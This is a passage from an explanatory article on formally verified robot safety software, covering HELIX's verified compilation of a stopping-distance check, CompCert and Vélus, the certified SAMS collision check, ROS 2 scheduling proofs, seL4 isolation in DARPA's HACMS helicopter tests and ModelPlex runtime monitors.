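The robot is at (xᵣ, yᵣ) and the obstacle at (xₒ, yₒ). The constants a₀, a₁ and a₂ depend only on the brakes, the motor, the reaction time and the obstacle's top speed, so engineers can compute them before the robot starts. For the robot in the earlier example, they are 0.1025, 1.1 and 0.5, so P at 1 m/s is 1.70 m, as before.

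HELIX translates this formula through a chain of languages, each closer to the machine than the last.

| Language | Form of the check | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| HCOL | A few operators on vectors, such as "evaluate a polynomial" and "find the larger distance" | Exact |
| Σ-HCOL | The same calculation in steps that each fill in part of a vector, ready to become loops | Exact |
| MSHCOL | Vectors become blocks of memory | Exact |
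| RHCOL | An ordinary program with loops and assignments | Exact |
| FHCOL | The same program with machine numbers | Doubles and 64-bit integers |
| LLVM code | Low-level instructions and jumps | Doubles and 64-bit integers |

In the first two languages, HELIX also rearranges the calculation to make it faster. It takes the steps from SPIRAL, an older program that generates fast numerical code and has no correctness proof. HELIX has a proved lemma for each rule that SPIRAL uses here, and Coq applies these lemmas in the same order. If a step changed the result, the proof would fail. This is translation validation, in which each translated program gets its own proof. For the last step, from FHCOL to LLVM code, Zaliva and colleagues instead wrote a compiler and proved it correct for every FHCOL program that it compiles and that runs without errors.

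Every version down to RHCOL gives exactly the same answer as the formula. RHCOL and FHCOL programs have the same text, but their arithmetic differs. For example, with the whole numbers that count loop steps and memory positions, 2 − 3 is 0 in RHCOL but wraps round to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 on the processor. Using that result as a memory position would be disastrous, so HELIX proves that each program's whole numbers stay in range.

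Doubles need a different argument, because their results really do differ from the exact ones. HELIX runs the FHCOL program with symbols in place of numbers to find out what it computes. The program has no branches that depend on its inputs, so one run is enough. The result for the stopping-distance check is still recognisable:

```
((0 + 1·a₀) + (1·v)·a₁) + ((1·v)·v)·a₂  <  max(max(0, |xᵣ − xₒ|), |yᵣ − yₒ|)
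```

The extra zeros and ones are starting values of loops.

### A margin for rounding errors

The exact formula and the compiled program can each answer "safe" or "unsafe", which gives four combinations.

| Exact answer | Computed answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The robot drives on, correctly |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The robot stops, correctly |
| Safe | Unsafe | The robot stops unnecessarily |
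| Unsafe | Safe | The robot may hit something |

Only the last combination is dangerous. To rule it out, Zaliva and colleagues limited the rounding errors with Gappa, a tool whose results Coq can check. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) presents another way to obtain such limits without trusting the analysis that finds them. Any such limit requires ranges for the inputs, since larger numbers have larger rounding errors. These are the ranges for HELIX:

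| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Obstacle's top speed V | 0 to 20 m/s |
| Robot's speed v | 0 to 20 m/s |
| Robot's greatest acceleration A | 0 to 5 m/s² |
| Robot's braking b | 1 to 6 m/s² |
| Time between decisions ε | 0.01 to 0.1 s |
| Each coordinate | −5,000 to 5,000 m |

With these ranges, the computed P is within 2 × 10⁻¹³ m of the exact one, and the computed D is within 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ m. The limit for D is easy to confirm by hand. Taking absolute values and maxima causes no rounding, so the only error comes from subtracting two coordinates. The difference is at most 10,000 m, and neighbouring doubles of that size are 2⁻³⁹ m apart. Rounding to the nearest one causes an error of at most half that gap, which is 2⁻⁴⁰ m, or about 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ m. P requires several roundings, but it is never more than about 624 m, so each rounding error is much smaller.

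In the worst case, the computed P is too small and the computed D too large. The two errors then add up to 1.11 × 10⁻¹² m, which Zaliva and colleagues use as a safety margin m. If P̂ and D̂ are the computed values, the program answers "safe" only if D̂ − P̂ is greater than m. It follows that

```
D − P  ≥  (D̂ − P̂) − 1.11 × 10⁻¹²  >  0
```

so the exact answer is "safe" too. The processor also rounds the difference D̂ − P̂, but this does no harm. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a difference that is at most m can't end up above m, as long as m is itself a double.

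The margin may make the robot stop unnecessarily, but only if D exceeds P by less than about 2.2 × 10⁻¹² m. That is far less than the width of an atom, so the margin has no practical drawback.

In an earlier project, described in *High-Assurance SPIRAL*, Franchetti, Low and colleagues handled rounding while the robot was driving. Their version of the check, generated by SPIRAL, computes lower and upper limits for each value. It ran on a ground robot called the Landshark and on a car, and kept a malicious operator from crashing them into an obstacle. HELIX does the rounding analysis in advance, so the running program needs only one extra subtraction.

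### What the HELIX theorem leaves out

The HELIX theorem assumes that a₀, a₁ and a₂ have already been computed in standard double arithmetic, exactly by the formulas above, because a different order of operations could round differently. It applies only to inputs within the ranges. It therefore doesn't cover the robot in the earlier example, whose brakes delivered only 0.8 m/s² on a slippery floor, which is below the range for b.

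Errors in the positions fed into the check matter much more than rounding. In *Guaranteeing Functional Safety*, Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012) allow for a 2% error in each wheel encoder, the sensor that measures how far a wheel has turned. A robot that relies on such sensors could misjudge a 10 m drive by 20 cm, about 180 billion times the rounding margin. HELIX compiles the version of the condition that assumes exact positions, so an engineer would have to use the version by Mitsch and colleagues that adds the position error Δp. Mathematically, increasing a₀ by Δp would be enough, but the theorem requires a₀ to follow its original formula, so part of the proof would need adjusting.

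#### After the LLVM code

The last unverified step is the translation to machine code, which HELIX leaves to the ordinary LLVM compiler. Zaliva and colleagues chose LLVM because it supports many kinds of processor. They expected other projects to supply a verified translation, but none existed when they wrote.

An ordinary compiler usually optimises a program before translating it. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimisations account for a significant share of LLVM's known bugs. An optimisation is correct if the new code refines the old code, which means the two need not match where the old code leaves a result undefined. For example, LLVM can mark the addition in x + 1 > x as never overflowing. The compiler may then replace the comparison with "true", although it would be false if x were the largest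 possible integer and the sum wrapped round to a negative number.

Liao and colleagues built a tool that writes a Lean proof outline for such a change. It handles the cases with undefined results automatically and leaves the rest to a language model, which also looks for a counterexample in case the change is wrong. Lean checks the proof or counterexample. In a test on 74 correct and 74 wrong changes, the tool proved all the correct ones and refuted 73 of the wrong ones. Its proofs can cover integers of any width and, for some kinds of loop, any number of repetitions. The established checker Alive2 needs fixed widths and examines only a limited number of repetitions.

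These proofs stop at optimised LLVM code and don't reach machine code. Optimising floating-point arithmetic is a separate difficulty because the order of additions can change the result. In doubles, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A compiler that rearranges sums for speed could therefore break HELIX's error limits. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (2025) is an early attempt to verify such optimisations.

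#### Eighty thousand lines for one check

HELIX consists of 80,017 lines of Coq, and the stopping-distance check becomes 368 lines of LLVM code. Only 3,390 of the Coq lines are specific to this check. Almost 34,000 deal with the step to LLVM code and can be reused for other formulas. A second formula should therefore need far less work, although somebody would have to analyse its rounding errors and assemble a new final theorem.

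### Verified compilers

Other projects start from a program instead of a formula and prove that compilation preserves its behaviour. The best known is CompCert, a compiler written and verified in Coq that translates most of C into assembly code, a readable form of machine code. An early version took three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, according to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015). People can prove properties of a C program in Coq, then use CompCert's theorem to show that the compiled code has the same properties, as *QED at Large* (2020) explains.

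CompCert and HELIX give complementary guarantees. If a C program adds 0.1 and 0.2, CompCert ensures that the compiled program gets the same rounded sum, 0.30000000000000004. It doesn't establish whether that sum is close enough to 0.3 for the robot to be safe. HELIX does, but its guarantee stops before machine code. If HELIX produced C instead of LLVM code, CompCert could extend the guarantee to machine code, though the last step of HELIX would need a new proof.

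A verified compiler has a trusted base too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes CompCert's, which includes the formal definitions of C and the assembly language, and the tool that turns the Coq version of CompCert into an executable program. CakeML, a variant of the programming language Standard ML with a compiler verified in HOL4, does not rely on such a tool because its developers used the compiler to compile itself. CakeML can also translate HOL4 functions into programs and prove each translation correct. Dandelion's developers used this feature to obtain a verified program for their slow calculations with fractions.

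#### Control programs in Lustre

Engineers often write control software in special languages. In Lustre, a program consists of equations between streams, which are endless sequences of values with one value per control cycle. The commercial tool SCADE uses Lustre, mainly for aircraft and spacecraft. This small example smooths a sensor reading s:

```
node smooth(s: float64) returns (y: float64)
let
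  y = 0.0 fby (0.9 * y + 0.1 * s);
tel
```

The operator `fby` stands for "followed by". In the first cycle y is 0, and in every later cycle it is 90% of its previous value plus 10% of the previous reading.

No processor can store an endless stream, so a compiler has to turn the equation into a stored value and code that updates it. The Lustre compiler Vélus does this in several steps, with Coq proofs, to reach the form of C that CompCert uses internally. CompCert then produces assembly code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes the resulting theorem as relating the behaviour of the Lustre program directly to that of the assembly code. An engineer can therefore reason about the equation for y and ignore the code that updates the stored value. Like CompCert, Vélus takes the rounded arithmetic in the program as given.

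The report itself is about Copilot, a language for writing runtime monitors that uses similar streams. Its developers check each generated C program separately. They considered adapting Vélus, but parts of it only support features that Copilot lacks, and they concluded that any verified compiler for Copilot would take considerable resources. Checking each program takes less work at first, but every new monitor needs its own check.

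### SAMS: a certified collision check in C

Robots already run a lot of C code, and researchers can prove such code correct directly. The German project SAMS, which began in 2006, did this for a collision check. Its partners were DFKI, the University of Bremen and the sensor maker Leuze. The SAMS software computes a safety zone, the area a vehicle could touch while braking to a stop. If a laser scanner detects an obstacle inside the zone, the vehicle brakes.

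The software receives a range of possible speeds and turning rates, the vehicle's outline and at least one measured braking distance. It assumes that the vehicle keeps its steering angle while braking, so every point of the vehicle moves along a circular arc or a straight line. Täubig and colleagues wrote specifications in Isabelle's notation directly above the C functions. The central one, slightly simplified, concerns a single braking movement of length s and turning angle α:

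```
∀ p ∈ ROBOT.  arc s α p ⊆ SAFETYZONE
```

The path of every point of the vehicle must stay inside the zone. The proof encloses each short arc in a triangle formed by the arc's two ends and the point where the tangents at those ends meet, much as triangles enclose the Bézier curves in the section on collisions. Since the vehicle's speed is never known exactly, the software combines the zones for the most extreme movements and adds a border to cover all movements in between. Isabelle also checked the proof that this border is wide enough.

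#### What SAMS proved

In Walter, Täubig and Lüth (2010), *Experiences in Applying Formal Verification in Robotics*, the computation of both the braking distance and the safety zone counts as formally proved. The longer 2012 article by Täubig and colleagues is more specific:

| Part of the software | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Braking-distance formula | Proof on paper from physical assumptions |
| C code for that formula | Isabelle proof that the code computes the formula |
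| Safety zone for one braking movement | Isabelle proof |
| Safety zone for a range of speeds | Isabelle proofs for most functions, the rest on paper |
| Conversion of the zone into distances for the laser scanner | Proof on paper, tests |
| Main function that calls all the others | Tests |
| Rounding and overflow | Tests |

Isabelle proofs covered 29 of the 39 C functions. The other ten were left out for lack of time, with the certification authority's agreement.

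The Isabelle proofs treat the program's numbers as exact. To measure the rounding errors, Täubig and colleagues compared the program with a higher-precision copy on random and extreme cases. They then widened the zone by 0.1% of its largest coordinate, or 1 mm per metre. This margin is about a billion times larger than the one in HELIX, but it is based on tests, so the rounding error on an untested input could in principle exceed it. Both margins are small compared with errors in the wheel sensors.

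#### What the certificate covers

The certification authority TÜV Süd Rail issued a letter of conformance confirming that the team followed the process in the international safety standard IEC 61508-3 when developing the software, at safety integrity level 3. This is the second-highest of four levels and one above what collision avoidance for such vehicles typically needs. The authority also stated that there are "no safety related objections" to using the software to compute safety zones.

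The certificate doesn't cover a complete robot, not even the project's own demonstration vehicle. Anyone who builds a robot with the software must make sure that the compiler and hardware work, the inputs are right, the computation finishes in time and the robot brakes when it should. Täubig and colleagues banned compiler optimisations for their own code, and they require a compiler that is certified or has a long record of reliable use. CompCert's theorem would be stronger evidence that the compiler works.

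The whole effort took about 30 person-months, not counting the time spent building the verification tool. One experienced industrial manager estimated that developing and certifying the same software in the usual way would take 12 person-months, and another estimated 87. Two estimates are weak evidence, but they suggest that formal proof need not take far more work, partly because it replaced most of the ordinary tests.

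The proofs also exposed an error in the specification. If a vehicle goes slightly faster than the highest speed at which its braking distance was measured, the software must extrapolate. The extrapolation originally used the square of the speed, which is right for constant deceleration. But brakes with limited power slow a fast vehicle less strongly, so the distance can grow with the cube of the speed, and the proof succeeded only with the cube. For a vehicle that needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, the square gives 1.21 m at 2.2 m/s, while the cube gives 1.33 m.

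Keeping the proofs up to date was harder. Swapping two statements in the C code could break a proof script even when the swap didn't affect the result, and someone then had to repair the script by hand.

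## Messages, timing and the operating system

The SAMS certificate leaves the robot's builder to ensure that the collision check gets the right inputs and finishes in time. This is hard to guarantee because the check shares the robot's computer with many other programs. Even a correct check fails if a laser reading reaches it half a second late, or if a faulty camera driver overwrites the robot's speed in the check's memory.

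### Nodes, topics and callbacks

Many robots connect their programs through ROS, the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS is middleware that carries messages between programs and usually runs on top of Linux. Its successor, ROS 2, appeared in 2017 and added support for real-time use. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) describe a ROS 2 system as a network of nodes that run at the same time, share no data and interact only through messages. For example, a laser-scanner node publishes its readings on a named channel called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. A node handles each kind of message with a callback, a function that runs when such a message arrives.

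A reading describes where the obstacles were when the scanner took it. If the robot and an obstacle approach each other at 1 m/s each, a reading 100 milliseconds old overstates the gap by 20 cm. The collision theorems also assume that the controller decides at least every ε seconds, and the controller's own code cannot ensure that.

### ROSCoq: messages and motion in one model

The Coq framework ROSCoq, which Abhishek Anand and Ross Knepper published in 2015, models messages and physical motion together. Sending or receiving a message is an event, and every event has a time stamp. A physical quantity, such as the robot's position or heading, is a function of time. Axioms about the devices connect messages to motion. For instance, once the motors receive a speed command, the robot's actual speed must be within a stated error of the commanded speed after a stated reaction time. Another assumption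 limits how long messages take to arrive.

Anand and Knepper used the framework for an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot that can turn on the spot. Their Coq program receives a target position and sends commands to turn towards it, stop, drive forward and stop again. They proved a bound on how far from the target the robot can end up, given the errors that the axioms allow.

Suppose the target is 1 m ahead of the robot and 1 m to its left, so the robot has to turn by 45° and then drive √2 m. If it turns at 0.5 radians per second and drives at 0.2 m/s, the turn should last π/2 seconds and the drive 5√2 seconds. Neither number has a finite decimal expansion, so ROSCoq programs represent a real number as a procedure that computes it to any requested accuracy. The program still has to approximate the durations before using them, but it sets the accuracy, so the proof can account for the error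 exactly. However, no program can always decide whether two real numbers represented this way are equal, because they may agree in every digit computed so far and differ in the next.

Delays cause larger errors than rounding. If the commands to start and stop turning both arrive 50 milliseconds late, the robot still turns for the right length of time. But if the start command arrives at once and the stop command is 50 milliseconds late, the robot turns 0.025 radians (1.4°) too far. If the same happens during the drive, the robot also drives 1 cm too far and stops about 3.7 cm from the target. With a target ten times as far away, the extra turn alone would put the robot 35 cm off.

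Anand and Knepper also ran the program on a physical iRobot Create and presented the results as experimental evidence that the system works. A run like this tests the axioms about motors and messages. The theorem does not cover ROS or the software that connects the Coq program to it. The limit on message delays is an assumption, so someone has to establish it separately.

### How late a callback can finish

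The response time is the time from a message's arrival to the end of its callback. Suppose a node has three callbacks. It runs one at a time, always finishes the one it has started, and then picks the waiting callback with the highest priority.

| Callback | Priority | Least time between messages | Longest running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake check | High | 20 ms | 2 ms |
| Path update | Medium | 50 ms | 5 ms |
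| Map update | Low | 200 ms | 12 ms |

A brake message waits longest when it arrives just after a map update has started. The brake check then waits for up to 12 ms and runs for 2 ms, so its response time is at most 14 ms. A path update that arrives at the same moment also waits for the brake check before running for 5 ms, so its response time is up to 12 + 2 + 5 = 19 ms.

During a longer delay, more messages can arrive, and handling them can extend the delay further. If the map update took 19 ms, a second brake message could arrive before the first brake check had finished. The path update would have to wait for both checks, and its response time would rise to 19 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 28 ms. A response-time analysis repeats this calculation until no further messages can arrive during the wait.

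Suppose the sensor sends a reading exactly every 20 ms and the brake check always takes 2 ms to run. One check may finish 2 ms after its reading arrives, and the next may be delayed and finish 14 ms after its reading, so 32 ms can pass between the two decisions. The collision proof assumes that at most ε passes between decisions. If an engineer set ε to 20 ms to match the sensor's rate, the proof wouldn't apply.

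ROS 2 can make the wait longer because its default executor, which runs a node's callbacks, collects a batch of waiting callbacks and runs the whole batch before starting another. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, a 2024 paper, points out that a high-priority task may therefore have to wait for every lower-priority one. In the example, a brake message that arrives just after the executor has collected a path update and a map update waits 17 ms instead of 12.

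#### Why the analyses need checking

Published timing analyses have a history of errors. Cars and many robots use the CAN bus, a network that sends messages in order of priority. A 1994 method for bounding its message delays had a flaw that was corrected only in 2007, according to *CertiCAN*, which checks such bounds in Coq. The original 2016 paper on *Prosa* cites an "alarming number of errata" in the field as a reason to have a proof assistant check every step.

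Prosa is a Rocq library of definitions and proofs about scheduling. Its theorems follow the example above: if messages arrive no faster than stated and callbacks run no longer than stated, every job finishes within a certain time. According to Prosa's *A Foundation for Formally Proven Schedulability Analysis*, its developers released version 0.6 in October 2025. In January 2026 they added pyRTA, a Python library that implements the analyses proved in Prosa, so engineers can compute bounds without writing Rocq.

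*RefinedProsa* (Bedarkar, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2025) mentions two published analyses of the ROS 2 executor that runs several callbacks in parallel. Both guaranteed a response time for tasks that could wait forever. The mathematics was sound for the model, but the model did not match how the executor collects waiting tasks.

### From the analysis to a C program

Bedarkar and colleagues wrote a scheduler called Rössl, in about 300 lines of C, and proved response-time bounds for the code itself. They designed it to resemble the default executor of ROS 2. It repeats the following steps forever:

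```
read new messages until none are left
pick the waiting job with the highest priority
run its callback to the end
```

The meaning of a C program does not specify how long any instruction takes, so the proof has to get timing information from outside the program. Bedarkar and colleagues divided Rössl's work into short actions, such as reading a message or selecting a job, and marked in the code where each one begins. Using RefinedC, a tool for proving C programs correct in Rocq, they proved that these actions always occur in a permitted order. They also proved that Rössl always selects the highest-priority job among those it has read, and idles only if none is waiting.

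They then attached a time stamp to each mark and assumed a longest duration for each action. The resulting timetable is something Prosa can analyse, although Prosa's earlier theorems ignored the time that a scheduler spends on its own work. For Rössl that time matters, since a burst of messages also causes a burst of reading. The final theorem is, in simplified form:

```
completion time  ≤  arrival time + R + J
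```

R accounts for the callbacks and the scheduler's own work. J covers a small gap between the theory and the code. If an urgent message arrives just after Rössl has stopped reading, Rössl may start a less urgent job. The proof treats such a message as if it had arrived slightly later, and J is the longest such shift. J is typically a few microseconds, while complete response-time bounds are usually tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

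The development has roughly 35,000 lines of specifications and proofs. About 24,000 of them convert sequences of actions into timetables and could be reused for other schedulers of the same type.

#### Where the time limits come from

The theorem assumes a longest running time for every callback, which engineers have to measure or obtain from analysis tools. One wrong figure can invalidate the bounds for the whole node. Rössl can't interrupt a callback that runs too long, so if the map update in the example occasionally takes 300 ms, the brake check may finish only after 302 ms. A robot driving at 1 m/s covers about 30 cm in that time.

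Linux can break the assumption too. ROS 2 nodes normally run as Linux processes, and Linux may pause one in the middle of a callback to run something else. The running times would then have to include the pauses. The theorem also covers only the C source code. Bedarkar and colleagues think CompCert's proof could extend it to the compiled program, as a related framework called VeriRT has done for other timing properties, but they have not attempted it.

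An alternative is to prove time limits for the operating system's own scheduler. ProKOS does this in Rocq by combining Prosa with RT-CertiKOS, a verified operating-system kernel. The scheduler regains control at every clock tick, so it can interrupt a callback. ProKOS treats the scheduler's work as a fixed share of each tick, which is simpler but less detailed than the accounting for Rössl.

### Has anyone verified ROS 2?

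Rössl resembles a part of ROS 2, but no robot running ROS 2 uses it. No substantial part of ROS 2 appears to have been proved correct in a proof assistant. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) compares twelve methods for analysing ROS 2's executors. Ten are mathematical analyses, two use model checking, and none uses a proof assistant.

Several groups have model-checked systems that use ROS 2. Choton, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2*, convert a ROS 2 program into a formal model and then into timed automata. They prove that the model and the automata allow the same runs, but the result applies to a robot only if the formal model matches what ROS 2 does.

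Trinh and colleagues modelled several robots that share a floor, and checked that the robots reach their goals without colliding or blocking each other. To make model checking possible, they replaced continuous positions and laser readings with discrete ones. They also wrote matching ROS 2 code by hand and ran simulations under similar conditions. The simulations confirmed the model checker's predictions, including some rare safety problems that ordinary simulation can easily miss. This is useful evidence that the model is good, but they acknowledge that it is still an open question how to ensure that code correctly represents a model.

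The tool matters less here than what is verified. A Rocq theorem about a simplified executor would have the same weakness as a model-checking result about one. The Rössl proof is stronger because it starts from the C code that runs.

Other work verifies the nodes and assumes that ROS itself works correctly. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives each node a contract stating what it assumes and guarantees, with rules for deriving properties of the whole system. Engineers can then verify each node by whatever method suits it. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers could not model-check a rover's planner on grids larger than 4 × 4. Their proof covered grids of any size, but only for a more abstract version of the planner. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues tried the new method on a rover that inspects a nuclear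 storage facility.

### What the seL4 proof guarantees

Timing proofs do not help if another program can change the controller's memory. The kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, is meant to prevent this. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Linux has a very large kernel, and an error anywhere in it can expose every program on the robot. seL4 is a much smaller kernel, with about 10,000 lines of C, which its developers have verified in Isabelle/HOL.

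The central theorem is that the C code refines its specification. On some processors, automatic tools also check that the machine code matches the C code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

Further theorems use the specification to show that programs cannot interfere with each other. A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, a kind of key that the kernel stores for it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two of these theorems. Authority confinement guarantees that a program never gains more access than the system's access policy permits. Integrity guarantees that a program can change data only where the policy allows it. If the policy gives a camera program no write access to the controller's memory, the first theorem guarantees that the program will never gain that access, and the second that it can't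 alter that memory, even if an attacker has replaced all of its code.

Integrity only guarantees that programs stay within the access policy. If an engineer mistakenly gives the camera program write access to the controller, seL4 will let the program damage the controller without violating integrity. A running system may contain tens of thousands of capabilities and other kernel objects, too many to set up by hand, so a tool called CAmkES generates the set-up from a diagram of components and connections. It also generates Isabelle/HOL proofs that the set-up matches the diagram.

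#### What the hardware has to do

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains unproved. The main items are these:

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines for ARM processors) | An error when a program enters or leaves the kernel |
| The start-up code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts in a state that the proofs do not cover |
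| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | A program reads outdated data or reaches the wrong memory |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A camera or network card overwrites the kernel |
| The hardware works as its formal model predicts | An overheated processor makes mistakes, or a cosmic ray changes a bit |

Cameras on robots often use direct memory access to deliver images quickly. Drivers for devices with this access need their own verification, because a bad driver could make the device overwrite the kernel.

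The seL4 project reports no functional errors in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, despite constant testing and use. In that time, its developers have found errors in unverified code, including the start-up code and support for several processor cores. Not every version of seL4 has every proof, so an engineer has to check which theorems hold for a particular processor and configuration.

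The theorems also do not cover leaks through timing, and a program can miss its deadline even if its memory is perfectly protected. Researchers have separately computed safe upper limits on how long seL4's own operations take, and a response-time analysis could use these limits.

### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this kind of isolation in its HACMS programme. The main vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. It has a flight computer, which controls the motors, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as the camera. In 2013, before the programme's changes, a team of professional hackers broke into the helicopter's software and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

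The researchers first redesigned the mission computer of a small quadcopter, then applied the same approach to the helicopter. In the quadcopter, the camera software and other untrusted programs run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux, on top of seL4. Only one component can pass commands to the flight computer, and it first checks that they come from the ground station. Since seL4 blocks every other route, a hacked camera program can't send flight commands. This protection depends on the checking component and its cryptography being correct, and it does not cover radio jamming.

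seL4 first ran the helicopter's mission computer in flight in July 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project timeline. DARPA's *HACMS* describes how the hackers then had six weeks to break into the modified system and failed. They next received access to the camera's part of the software, but could not get out of it or disrupt anything else. In a flight in February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer with people on board. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot did not have to touch the controls.

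DARPA describes the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the camera's partition, but this guarantee depends on assumptions about the hardware, drivers and set-up. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that the tools did not prove the security of the system as a whole. Most of the helicopter's software had no correctness proof either. The attacks tested whether a compromised program could reach the flight controls, not whether the flight software would avoid obstacles such as hills.

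Boeing's engineers, who were not experts in formal verification, did most of the work of changing an existing helicopter. This may be the most encouraging result for builders of other robots. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

#### From one helicopter to teams of drones

A later DARPA programme, PROVERS, is trying to make such methods easier for ordinary engineers to use. Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that a team led by the aerospace company Collins ran its unmodified drone autonomy software in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. The software planned and flew a surveillance mission for several drones, with the same flight behaviour as in an earlier demonstration. This time the aircraft were simulated, and only the computer running seL4 was real.

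Two of the applications ran in the simulation environment instead of on that computer, because the autonomy software needs several processor cores to be fast enough and seL4's multicore support was still under development in September 2025. The team planned to add multicore support, move to new flight hardware, and introduce a firewall and a program that monitors for unusual behaviour.

Putting existing software into one virtual machine is quick, but it limits what seL4 can protect. seL4 separates that machine from the rest of the system, but the programs inside it still depend on Linux to separate them from each other. If collision avoidance shares the virtual machine with a faulty mission planner, the seL4 proofs do not rule out the planner disrupting it.

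## From the model to the physical robot

seL4 can keep a hacked camera program out of the controller's memory, but no operating system can keep the robot's wheels from slipping. The collision theorem for the corridor robot is about a hybrid program of four lines. It applies to a physical robot only as long as the robot and the corridor behave as those four lines allow.

### How the corridor robot can differ from its model

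The robot may drive only if its distance d from the obstacle is at least εV. For the robot Bohrer and colleagues used, this minimum was 5.5 cm (V = 25 cm/s, ε = 220 ms), and d excluded the 2.5 cm the robot needs to roll to a stop.

Each case in this table breaks a different assumption and can end in a collision, even though the theorem is true and the code is correct. The cases are invented, but a sensor error of 3 cm is realistic for this robot.

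| Kind of mismatch | Case in the corridor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | An engineer sets ε to 180 ms, so the robot may drive at d = 4.5 cm, but the next cycle takes 220 ms | The robot goes up to 1 cm too far |
| Omitted force | The floor slopes downhill, and the robot needs 4 cm to roll to a stop | It goes up to 1.5 cm too far |
| Sensor error | The sensor gives d as 7 cm when it is really 4 cm | It goes up to 1.5 cm too far |
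| Broken hardware | A motor's electronics freeze and ignore the command to stop | It drives into the obstacle at full speed |
| Other agents | Someone pushes a trolley towards the robot at 1 m/s | The gap can shrink by 27.5 cm in one cycle |

A better model can account for some of the differences between the model and the physical robot. The conditions that Mitsch and colleagues proved cover sensor errors, weak brakes and moving obstacles, but only up to stated limits, and real conditions may exceed any limit. Researchers therefore also use runtime monitors, which check the model's assumptions while the robot is driving.

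### Deriving a monitor from the proof

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand may forget a condition or reverse an inequality. ModelPlex, a feature of KeYmaera X developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the monitor from the model and proves that the monitor is correct.

Write d, v and t for the values before the controller's decision, and d⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ for the values after it. The safety theorem covers every run of the model, so a decision is safe if the model's controller could have made it too. In KeYmaera X's notation, this condition is

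```
⟨ctrl⟩ (d⁺ = d ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ t⁺ = t ∧ t ≤ ε)
```

One run with matching values is enough here, because the theorem has already established that all runs are safe.

A robot can't evaluate this formula directly because it contains a program. KeYmaera X eliminates the program piece by piece, as it does in a safety proof:

- The choice between driving and stopping becomes "or".
- The test ?(d ≥ εV) becomes the condition d ≥ εV.
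- The command v := * allows any speed, and the test after it leaves the condition 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V.
- The command v := 0 becomes v⁺ = 0.
- The timer reset becomes t⁺ = 0. The controller never changes d, so d⁺ = d.

The result is the controller monitor, which also contains the model's conditions on the constants:

```
((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0)
  ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d ∧ ε ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0
```

This check takes one multiplication and a few comparisons. If a command fails it, the robot uses a fallback, which here is to stop. The fallback must also pass the monitor in every state that satisfies the loop invariant. This is easy to prove for the corridor robot, because v⁺ = 0 always satisfies the first line.

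The monitor and the fallback together are the small piece of trusted code that lets the path planner stay unverified.

### Comparing the motion with the model

The controller monitor checks only decisions. To check the physics, the robot needs another monitor that checks the next sensor readings. This is called the plant monitor, because engineers call the physical part of a system the plant.

According to the model, the new distance should be exactly d − v·t⁺. A monitor that required this would raise an alarm in almost every cycle, since no sensor is perfect. But the safety proof never used the exact distance. It used only the invariant d ≥ v(ε − t), so the plant monitor can be more tolerant:

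```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε  ∧  d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)
```

If this holds, d⁺ is at least zero, so the next cycle starts in a state that the theorem covers. The check also passes when the robot moves more slowly than commanded or the obstacle moves away. These cases don't match the model exactly, but they don't make a collision more likely.

When the plant monitor's check fails, there is no verified fallback, because every proof about the robot assumed that the physical model was right. The generated program leaves its control loop and reports the violation. Code supplied by the engineer then takes over and usually tries to stop the robot.

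#### A dangerous command

Suppose the robot is at d = 5 cm and a faulty planner requests 25 cm/s. The controller monitor's condition for driving fails because 5 cm is less than εV, which is 5.5 cm. The requested speed is also not zero, so the monitor rejects the command and the fallback sets the speed to zero. After 200 ms, the sensor still reads 5 cm. This reading passes the plant monitor, which requires only that the distance is at least 0 and that the cycle took no more than 220 ms.

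At d = 6 cm, the controller monitor would accept the same command. After 200 ms, the robot should be at d = 1 cm. The cycle might last another 20 ms, in which the robot could cover another 0.5 cm, so the plant monitor accepts any reading of at least 0.5 cm. A reading of 0.8 cm passes even though the model predicts 1 cm, but a reading of 0.3 cm raises the alarm.

### Three provers and what they leave to trust

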